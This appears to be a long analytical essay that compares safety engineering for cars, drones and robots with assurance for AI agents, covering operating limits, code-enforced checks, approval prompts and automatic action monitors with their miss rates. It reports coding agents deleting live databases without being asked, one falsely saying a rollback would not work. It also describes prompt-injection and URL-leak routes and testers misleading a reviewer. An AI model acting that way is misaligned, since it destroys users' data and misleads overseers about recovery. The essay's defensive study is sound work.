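The 2025–26 flu vaccine missed subclade K but still prevented about 30% of adult hospital admissions, because immunity to one strain often gives some protection against related strains. A filter gives no such partial protection against an email that reliably gets past it. The attacker can also send that email to every customer the same day, whereas subclade K took months to spread while laboratories watched it.

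Evidence about an agent therefore needs two expiry rules. When the developer changes the model, the instructions or the tools, the release can trigger a new test of whatever the change affects. Websites, connected services and attackers can change without any such signal, so the evidence should also expire after a fixed time. For flu vaccines that time is a year, because flu is seasonal. For an agent, it must depend on what the agent can do, and a month may be too long for one that can make bank transfers.

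## Operating limits for cars, drones and agents

Evidence about a self-driving car applies only within certain operating limits, which the car industry writes down and calls the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines these limits as the conditions for which engineers designed a driving system. They can include geography, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain roads and traffic.

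A self-driving system's operating limits might restrict it to motorways in a single region, in daylight, in nothing worse than light rain and below 60 km/h. ISO (2023) published a standard format for such limits, mainly for cars that can drive themselves only under some conditions. For a car that could drive itself anywhere, which the industry calls level 5, the standard gives the limits as "unlimited". A company that says its email assistant can help with anything is making something close to a level 5 claim.

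### Why limits make a test programme meaningful

Suppose a carmaker sorts driving into four kinds of road, four kinds of weather, two of light and five bands of speed. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 160 combinations. The motorway system is limited to one kind of road, two of weather, one of light and two speed bands, which gives only four combinations. With 10,000 test drives, the maker could test each of the 160 combinations about 62 times, or each of the four 2,500 times. If no drive fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate in each combination below about 5% without the limits and below 0.12% with them.

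Drives within one combination of operating conditions still differ. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that statistical testing works only if testers draw their tests at random from the real pattern of use. That is hard when nobody has described the pattern.

Limits can also exclude rare events that testing would never find. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the safety of critical computer systems, borrow an example from the car safety researcher Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion uses. Both systems go badly wrong about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, practically all of the first system's faults have appeared, and its maker can repair them. Only about 1% of the second system's faults have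 appeared, so repairing those barely lowers its failure rate.

A car can go outside its operating limits even when they are written down. BSI (2023) has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a car may meet where people actually use it, because some of these may lie outside its limits. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reported that the head of the US crash investigation agency had written to Tesla about its driver-assistance system, complaining that the company had not responded to recommendations her agency had made four years earlier.

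To enforce an operating limit, a car has to detect when it is about to cross that limit. It can do much of this with a map, a clock and a rain sensor. Detection is harder for an email assistant built for routine mail, because the same inbox also receives legal threats, job offers and fraud, and no sensor can distinguish these from routine messages.

### A limiter around an untrusted controller

Engineers can also limit what a machine does, whatever it encounters. People who write about AI tend to call any such limit a "guardrail". The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024) asks whether that idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls. An exclusion zone for a drone is an example of a specific control.

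Suppose a neural network flies a delivery drone that must stay out of the airspace around a hospital's helicopter pad. Nobody can inspect the network and prove that it will always do so. The engineers therefore add a limiter, a short conventional program between the network and the motors. Many times a second, the limiter reads the drone's position and speed and calculates how much room the drone needs to stop. If the zone is closer than that, the limiter overrides the network and brakes. The distance is

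*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*,

where *v* is the speed towards the zone, *t* the delay before braking starts, *a* the weakest braking to expect in bad wind, and *e* the largest error in the measured position. At 15 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking of 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the limiter has to act 3 + 22.5 + 5 = 30.5 metres from the zone.

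The argument that the drone stays out of the zone depends on the map, the position sensor, the brakes and a few lines of code. It does not depend on the neural network, so it still holds after the network is retrained. However, an attacker who could fake the satellite signal might still steer the drone into the zone.

A limiter this simple also needs less testing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if we know only that a system ran for *n* hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* without failure. If engineers have examined the design and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same failure-free run supports a prediction of about 10*n* hours. Engineers can reach that confidence about a page of code, but Bloomfield and Rushby think they cannot reach it about a neural network.

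The design works less well when the limiter has to identify objects around it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept it for a vehicle confined to a mapped area, but a car in traffic must also avoid pedestrians, and recognising them takes machine learning. If the limiter and the controller rely on the same picture of the road, neither will protect a pedestrian missing from it. A cruder limiter with its own radar avoids this problem but brakes too often. It might brake hard for a cardboard box that the controller had correctly classified as safe to drive over.

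### Safety cases

The argument about the drone is a small safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It uses the UK Ministry of Defence definition, which requires the argument to be supported by evidence and to concern a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case for the drone therefore does not cover flying in storms if the operating limits exclude them.

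The case has a main claim, that the drone never enters the zone, and four supporting claims about the map, the position error, the braking and the code. Each supporting claim needs its own evidence, such as a survey, flight tests or a code review. A good reviewer then looks for doubts, for example whether the drone still brakes at 5 metres per second squared when its battery is low. Bloomfield and Rushby call these doubts "defeaters", and want the developer to refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

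Carmakers now need safety cases too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case and a safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the draft rules relied more on these, and on monitoring cars in service, than on strict tests with pass marks. So even with operating limits, the car industry does not treat validation as a finite list of tests.

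A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers are heading that way, because most of their safety cases argue only that a finished model showed no dangerous behaviour when tested. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and that bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that developers would do better to collect evidence than to write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence.

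*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers develop critical systems. The engineers describe the environment, decide what the system should do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that the requirements cover the hazards. They do all this before they specify the design, build it, verify it and assemble the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of this can help with AI, especially examining the whole system instead of the model alone, using limiters in several layers, and planning for recovery.

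Other steps transfer badly. The maker of a general model doesn't know where people will use it, so whoever builds the application has to identify the environment, hazards and requirements. Verification is difficult for everyone, because nobody understands in enough detail how a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

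They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the software against its requirements. The failures came from requirements that did not cover the hazards, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. An agent could likewise obey every rule in its code and still do harm that the rules' author never considered.

### Writing limits for the email assistant

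The email and browsing assistant could have operating limits like these:

| Limit | Can code check it exactly? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email only people the owner has written to before | Yes | A criminal may have taken over a contact's account |
| Spend at most $50 per payment and $200 per month | Yes | Fraud below the cap |
| Read files, but never change or delete them | Yes | Leaks |
| Open only websites on a list | Yes | Hostile text on a listed site |
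| Deal only with routine mail | No | Disagreement about what is routine |
| Share nothing confidential | No | Disagreement about what is confidential |

The spending cap gives the developer evidence of a maximum loss, which no attack test can provide. If the payment tool is the only way to spend money and the cap works, the owner cannot lose more than $200 a month through it, however clever the attacker is or however many emails he sends. The developer can establish this limit without knowing the attack success rate. The cap has to cover the whole month, because a limit of $50 per payment alone would still allow a hundred payments.

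Exact limits can be weaker than they sound. An assistant with read-only access to files can still leak what it reads, because a web address can carry text. After reading a tax return, it could add the owner's income to the end of an address on an attacker's site, and opening that page would send the attacker the figure. Read-only access to files therefore protects against leaks only when combined with the limits on websites and recipients.

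"Share nothing confidential" is a difficult rule to apply because whether something is confidential depends on who is asking and why. A price list may be meant for customers but confidential from competitors. In a similar example from Bloomfield and Rushby, someone asks a language model to rewrite a text. The person may be a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising plagiarism, and a limiter with access only to the text cannot distinguish the two. They conclude that general principles built into general-purpose AI can't provide assurance, because applying them correctly requires an accurate model of the situation.

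The developer can replace the vague rule with an exact one. For instance, once the assistant has opened a file in a folder marked "private", the software could block all outgoing email until the owner starts a new session. This would stop many leaks, but it would also stop the assistant from sending a tax return to an accountant when the owner asks. It also wouldn't protect a confidential file that the owner forgot to put in the folder.

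### Combinations of services

Several researchers want to extend operating limits to AI in general. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes describing an AI system's limits by categories that include its application and the people involved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) tries this for one industry and lists 52 candidate uses, from retail banking to insurance. It says the list is preliminary and the set of possible uses is open. An incomplete list matters because a guarantee made for one set of conditions does not hold outside them, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) stresses.

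A list of uses also leaves out how the services interact. An assistant connected to ten services with five actions each would have 50 possible actions. That allows 50³ = 125,000 sequences of three actions and 312.5 million sequences of five.

Cars also meet endless variety, but testers can manage it because driving conditions mostly vary smoothly. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 40 km/h and at 50 km/h will probably stop at 45. An assistant's tools don't vary smoothly, so if it passes one test with a calendar and another with a bank account, testers still learn little about how it will behave with both. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. For example, the assistant might attach a draft contract to a calendar event so that the owner can find it, then invite a supplier to the same event a week later. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they may show the supplier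 the contract.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a related gap in theory. Provable defences rest on a precise assumption about what an attacker cannot do, such as factoring a very large number, and it is unclear what that assumption should be for agents.

Instead of listing every sequence of actions, a developer can check each action that could do harm. For example, the software can compare a payment with the cap just before the money leaves, whatever steps led to it. The drone's limiter works the same way. This approach covers only the harmful actions that the developer can identify and describe exactly.

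### How many rules can code enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how far such checks can go. They call the checks symbolic guardrails, meaning rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five had a general set of rules precise enough to verify, all of them for agents with a particular job and none among the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents.

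Hong and colleagues then examined the rules in three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | The agent's job | Rules that code could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 |

In total, code could enforce 93 of 126 rules (74%). Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, or requiring the user to press a button before the agent acts. The remaining rules included those on tone, not making things up and asking questions in a set order. Some depended on judgment. For example, an airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in many ways. Code could require the exact word "compensation", but that would change the rule.

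The team ran the agents with the full rules in their instructions, once with the code checks and once without:

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
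| Medical records, user tries to break a rule | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

The checks cut violations to zero in every test because the same code that defined a violation also blocked it. It is more informative to look at how often agents without the checks broke rules they had been told to follow, even when nobody was trying to trick them. Models newer than GPT-5 may do so less often, but the airline results suggest that better models still commit some violations.

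The agents completed more tasks with the checks in all four comparisons, although the gains in the airline tests were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5's gain there was one task out of 50. When a check blocked an action, the agent received an explanation and could try something else. Hong and colleagues think this is why it often went on to finish the task correctly.

This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that rules outside the model often made agents much less useful. I think the difference comes mostly from the tasks. In airline customer service, cancelling a ticket against the rules is usually the wrong answer, so blocking it doesn't make the agent less useful. A general assistant with an open request has no such rules, and a strict limit is more likely to block something the assistant's owner wanted.

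The study has several weaknesses as evidence about real use. A language model played the users, and real customers may be more confused, persistent or inventive. Hong and colleagues counted violations only of rules that code could enforce, so the zero counts don't cover the other 26% of rules. Language models also wrote the rules for the medical benchmark, and the researchers left out ten enforceable rules that needed medical expertise, such as the right dosage units for particular drugs.

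Some checks also depend on information from the agent. To cancel a ticket, for example, the agent has to supply a customer number, which the code compares with the one on the ticket. If an impostor gives the agent the real customer's number and nothing else verifies identity, the check will pass. A car's limiter has the same weakness if it relies on the controller for information about the road.

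### The price of narrow limits

The medical benchmark provides a rare measurement of the effect of narrowing an agent's tools alone. With two general tools that could send almost any request to the records system, the agent broke an enforceable rule in 39% of runs and completed 64% of tasks. When the researchers replaced these with eight specific tools, before adding any checks, violations fell to 23% and completed tasks to 59%. Adding the checks then raised completion to 67%, so in this case the final agent was no less useful than the unrestricted one.

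The email assistant would probably lose more. Suppose its owner sends 40 emails a week, six of them to new people. A strict limit on recipients would make the assistant useless for those six, which may include the new customers the owner cares about most. The developer could have the assistant ask for approval instead of refusing. Six requests a week seem bearable, but similar limits on websites, files and payments could bring the total back to thirty a day, and then the owner may approve them without reading them.

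The evidence for a limit gets weaker as the developer relaxes it. If the assistant cannot email strangers at all, the limit depends on code. If it can email them only with the owner's approval, the limit also depends on the owner's attention. If it can email them only when appropriate, the limit depends on the model, and the developer can show that it holds only with the kinds of tests that adaptive attackers defeat.

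### Should general agents become several narrow ones?

Hong and colleagues believe that agents for particular jobs can be safe and useful in many businesses where general-purpose agents remain too risky. Bloomfield and Rushby, like AI Now, think the hazards of a specific application are easier to list than those of a general model. They add that a specific function removes some hazards, since a medical adviser doesn't need to answer questions about hacking.

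On this view, the email assistant should become three agents. A reader summarises mail and can't send anything. A correspondent writes to known contacts but never sees mail from strangers. A payer handles invoices under the spending cap. Each has limits that a developer can write down and test, and a hostile email reaches only the reader, which can't act on it.

But the three have to communicate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* counts the channel between agents as part of the system's operating limits, including the messages, delegated tasks and credentials that pass through it. If the reader can send the payer a free-form summary, that summary may contain a stranger's instruction. The developer can restrict the reader to passing on only an invoice number, an amount and a payee from an approved list. This removes most of the risk, but the assistant can no longer handle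 an unusual request such as "pay the plumber half now and explain why".

Defenders of general agents add that handling unusual requests is the reason to have an agent. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds language-model agents best suited to open-ended work where nobody can list every case beforehand. It describes conventional control software as more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive jobs with few scenarios. If a developer restricts an agent to cases that can all be listed in advance, an ordinary program might do the job better.

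That reply is a stronger objection to limiting what people can ask than to limiting what the agent can do. The airline agent has to understand any complaint in any wording, which an ordinary program does badly, but it can take only a few actions, and code can check most of those. A developer could treat the email assistant the same way, letting it read and draft almost anything while setting exact limits on payments, deletions and recipients. The worst remaining case is free text sent to a stranger, because no exact limit covers its content. The owner either reads the message first or relies on the model and its filters.

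## Robot stops, force limits and actions that cannot be undone

If the email assistant starts deleting the wrong folder, its owner will want to stop it at once. Factories have relied on stopping machines for decades, because a robot arm at rest usually cannot hurt anyone. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a state that does no further harm and that an operator can put the system into at any moment. Robot engineers can also measure how hard a machine may press on someone's hand before it hurts, which gives them a physical threshold for harm.

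### How hard may a robot push?

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the one from 2011. Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots in workplaces. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot depends on the tool fitted to it, such as a knife, and on its task and surroundings, as well as on the arm itself.

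One way to protect workers is to let the robot touch them but limit the force. The standard limits force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, and distinguishes clamping, where the person cannot pull away, from a bump, where they can. According to Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, the clamping limit for hands and fingers is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's accident insurers, explains how to check such limits. The integrator lists the ways the robot could hit or trap someone, such as a worker reaching for a falling part. The robot then runs into a spring-mounted sensor that stands in for the body part. If the force or pressure is too high, the application fails, and the integrator has to slow the robot down, pad it or reshape the tool. A change to the program or the parts requires new measurements,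 so evidence about robots also goes out of date.

The force limits come from research on people. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that, depending on the risk, they mark the point where either pressure becomes pain or minor injuries such as small bruises begin. These points are not exact. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the standard's limits, while the most that people could bear was above them. But researchers can settle such disagreements by testing more volunteers.

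No instrument can measure the harm done by leaked information the way a sensor measures a robot's contact force. A leaked ten-character password may do more harm than 10,000 leaked pages of old newsletters.

### Keeping a distance

A robot can also slow down as someone approaches and stop before they meet. The calculation resembles the one for the drone near the hospital, except that the person is moving too. The robot needs a distance of

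*d* = *h*(*T* + *v*/*a*) + *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*,

where *h* is the person's walking speed, *v* the robot's speed towards them, *T* the delay before braking starts, *a* the braking and *C* a safety margin. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a delay of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 25 centimetres. A robot moving at one metre a second would then have to start stopping when the person is

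0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 metres

away. Engineers can measure the delay and the braking before anyone enters the room, and nobody's walking speed depends on how well the robot brakes.

Frequent stops reduce how much work a robot completes. In a simulation lasting just over four hours, a conventional controller of this type halted so often that the robot completed only 41 laps of its task, while one that could swerve out of the way completed 994. But Parma and colleagues' own controller brakes as hard as it can when it cannot find a safe movement. They consider this the safest response, and it usually is for an arm bolted to the ceiling.

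### When cutting the power does harm

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on so that the machine can hold its position.

Even a fixed arm doesn't always become safe when it stops. Gravity can pull an unpowered arm down, so the 2025 standard requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails. A stopped arm may still be pinning someone's hand to a table, so DGUV wants workers to have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

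A humanoid robot is a much bigger exception, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. *Beyond the Collision*, a Machine Design article by a supplier to the industry, warns that cutting the power makes the robot fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Tech Briefs reported that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained at a trade show that the industry did not have even a basic emergency stop button.

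Prather argued in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, that existing standards overlook dynamic stability. ISO is writing a separate standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively keep their balance, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026. A robot could avoid falling by crouching or sitting before the power goes off, but that requires a working balance controller, which may be the part that has failed.

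### Stopping an agent halfway

Suppose an agent has to move 1,000 invoices from an old folder to a new one. It copies the files, verifies that the copies match, and deletes the originals. The owner stops it partway through:

| When the stop comes | Where the invoices are | Immediate harm |
|---|---|---|
| After copying 400 | All in the old folder, 400 also in the new one | Clutter |
| During verification | All in both folders | None, if nobody relies on the unchecked copies |
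| After deleting 400 originals | All in the new folder, 600 also in the old one | Anyone using the old folder is missing 400 |

The stop does harm in the third step. If the company's payment program still reads the old folder that night, it will pay 600 invoices and miss 400. A restart could do more harm, because a new session with no record of the interrupted job might make the new folder match the old one and delete the only copies of 400 invoices.

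Even a stop during copying can do harm. If the owner wanted the files moved because the old folder was public by mistake, the stop leaves 1,000 confidential invoices exposed.

Database software handles part of this problem with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. But a transaction normally covers only one system, so reversing it would not recall an email the agent may already have sent to the accountant with the new folder's address.

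An agent therefore needs something like a Category 1 stop, in which it finishes the current file, records what it has done and then halts. This takes time, and if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, a few more seconds may be enough for it to send a document. It is safer for ordinary code to do the cleanup, so that the model can take no further actions once someone has pressed stop.

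Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two kinds of stop in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approval prompts. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software halts the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present. Stopping makes sense for an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions, but it can leave a job like the invoice move half done.

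### Leaks, alterations and loss of access

Informational harm comes in three kinds, and they differ in how far anyone can undo them:

| Harm | Example | Does a backup help? | Does a delay help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | A stranger receives the owner's tax return | No | Only before the message leaves |
| Alteration | A supplier's bank account number changes | Yes, if it is older than the change | Yes, if someone notices in time |
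| Loss of access | A folder of contracts disappears | Yes | Yes, if someone notices in time |

The owner can sometimes limit the damage from a leak, for example by changing a leaked password, but they can't change a leaked medical history. Holding outgoing email for ten minutes would let the owner cancel a bad message if they checked the outbox in that time.

Backups have limits too. If the system keeps them for 30 days and the owner discovers a wrong account number 40 days after it was entered, every remaining backup contains the wrong number. Restoring the correct number also wouldn't recover payments already sent to a criminal.

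Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a ten-point scale for the severity of an agent's actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code, which counts as irreversible harm, scores 10. This ordering seems right, but a language model assigned the scores, so they are judgements rather than measurements such as the force on a spring.

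### A database deleted in nine seconds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The backups also appeared to be gone.

Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains how this could happen. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. While working on something else, it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to the whole account.

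A person who deleted the same database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, which carried out deletions immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread about another customer's database that disappeared on April 13, an employee had explained that such deletions were permanent.

PocketOS was luckier, because Railway had restored its data by April 27, apparently in full, after first indicating that it could not (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway presumably used its off-site "disaster backups", which the agent's token could not erase. It then extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to backups.

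A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent is enough when a company's main database vanishes, because customers complain within minutes. It is less useful for a folder that people open only on working days. If an agent deletes one at 6 p.m. on a Friday, nobody arrives until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

Two other cases also ended in recovery. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a user's live data and then said that a rollback would not work. The user recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025), so an agent's claims about what it can undo are poor evidence. In the other case, a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reported that Amazon's cloud service restored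 the data within 24 hours after the owner paid for faster support. He then added more backups, protection against deletion and daily restore tests, but did not change the agent.

For an AI agent that can delete data, regularly testing restores from backup is the closest equivalent to repeatedly pressing a robot's stop button. A backup that restores correctly every morning is good evidence that deleted data can be recovered, whichever model the agent runs on and whatever led it to delete the data. This holds only if the agent cannot access the backup.

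### What people approve

Approval prompts are supposed to let users catch a harmful action before anyone needs a backup. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more carefully than individual commands.

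Anthropic then tested people's attention directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

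The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed, so combining the two would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 75 percentage points, though people protecting their own data might do better than testers in an artificial project. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default.

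Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

### What automatic checks miss

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The two companies have published these error rates:

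| Source | Actions tested | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study | Missed 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Artificial actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 9.7% |
| Anthropic | 10,000 ordinary actions by employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
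| Trębacz and colleagues | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | Blocked 0.9% |

The 17% is the most realistic miss rate because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

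The results against prompt injection look much better, but they are weaker evidence of how well the check works. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model.

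### How reliable is a robot's stop?

Robot standards express the reliability of a stop as a probability of dangerous failure per hour. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists about the draft revision, lists a probability below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ as one option. At that limit, a stop function would fail dangerously about once in 258 years of continuous operation.

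The robot figure counts failures per hour, while the figures for agents count misses per harmful action. To compare them, suppose that a worker walks through a light beam once a day and triggers the robot's protective stop. If each failure comes to light at the next attempted stop, the share of stops that fail is

24 × 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 94,000. The automatic check missed about one in nine of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and about one in six of the real actions that went too far.

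Robot makers don't demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, because by the rule of three that would take almost seven million hours without a failure. Engineers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the parts, and often duplicate the circuit so that one fault cannot disable the safety function. Two checks on an agent can also back each other up, but only if they don't fail on the same cases. If each misses 10% of cases and their failures are independent, together they miss 1%. They still miss 10% if both miss the same cases, for example because the same misleading emails affect both. Anthropic tries to avoid this by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and withholding web pages, file contents and the agent's own explanations.

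The comparison is unfair to agents in one respect, because a light beam only has to detect that something has crossed it, while an action check has to work out what the user wanted. Because the action check is harder, a developer who adopts the idea of a stop from robotics cannot also adopt the robot's reliability figure.

Attackers can defeat safeguards on both AI agents and robots. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to offer guarantees. The 2025 robot standard requires an assessment of cyber threats because an intruder could switch off a robot's safety functions. Text can also mislead robots and cars guided by vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, so these machines differ less from agents in this respect.

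Another useful idea for agent developers in the robot standards is to demand less reliability from safeguards on machines that can do little damage. The 2025 edition has a separate class for robots limited to 10 kilograms of moving parts, 50 newtons of force and a speed of 250 millimetres a second. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the controls on these robots usually have to meet a lower standard.

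For agents, the corresponding distinction is whether someone can undo the action. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful actions a year, of which 80 are deletions or alterations and 20 are leaks. A check that misses 11% lets through about nine deletions or alterations and two leaks. If the company keeps tested backups that the agents cannot reach, it can probably repair most of the nine. It cannot undo the two leaks, so it makes sense to put the strictest limits on what leaves the company. Auto mode already does some of this. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

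## Waymo's crash record and what agents lack for a comparable one

Unlike a robot's stop function, driving software has no parts with known failure rates, so the most direct evidence of its safety is the number of crashes over a known distance. Waymo, a taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, now has a long enough record on public roads to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

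### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to support the claim with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would mean waiting for about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove such cars safe by test-driving them before release.

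By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* put its pace that spring at more than 4 million miles a week, so it presumably passed 275 million in early July. This does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo drove most of those miles running a taxi service. It first had to decide on other grounds, using a safety case, that the cars were safe enough, and it treats the crash record as a later check on that decision.

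Even now Waymo draws no conclusion about deaths. At the national rate, 271 million miles would produce about three, which is too few for a useful comparison. The company instead compares outcomes that happen more often. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
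| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, mostly by Waymo researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest, covered 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

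### Which crashes count?

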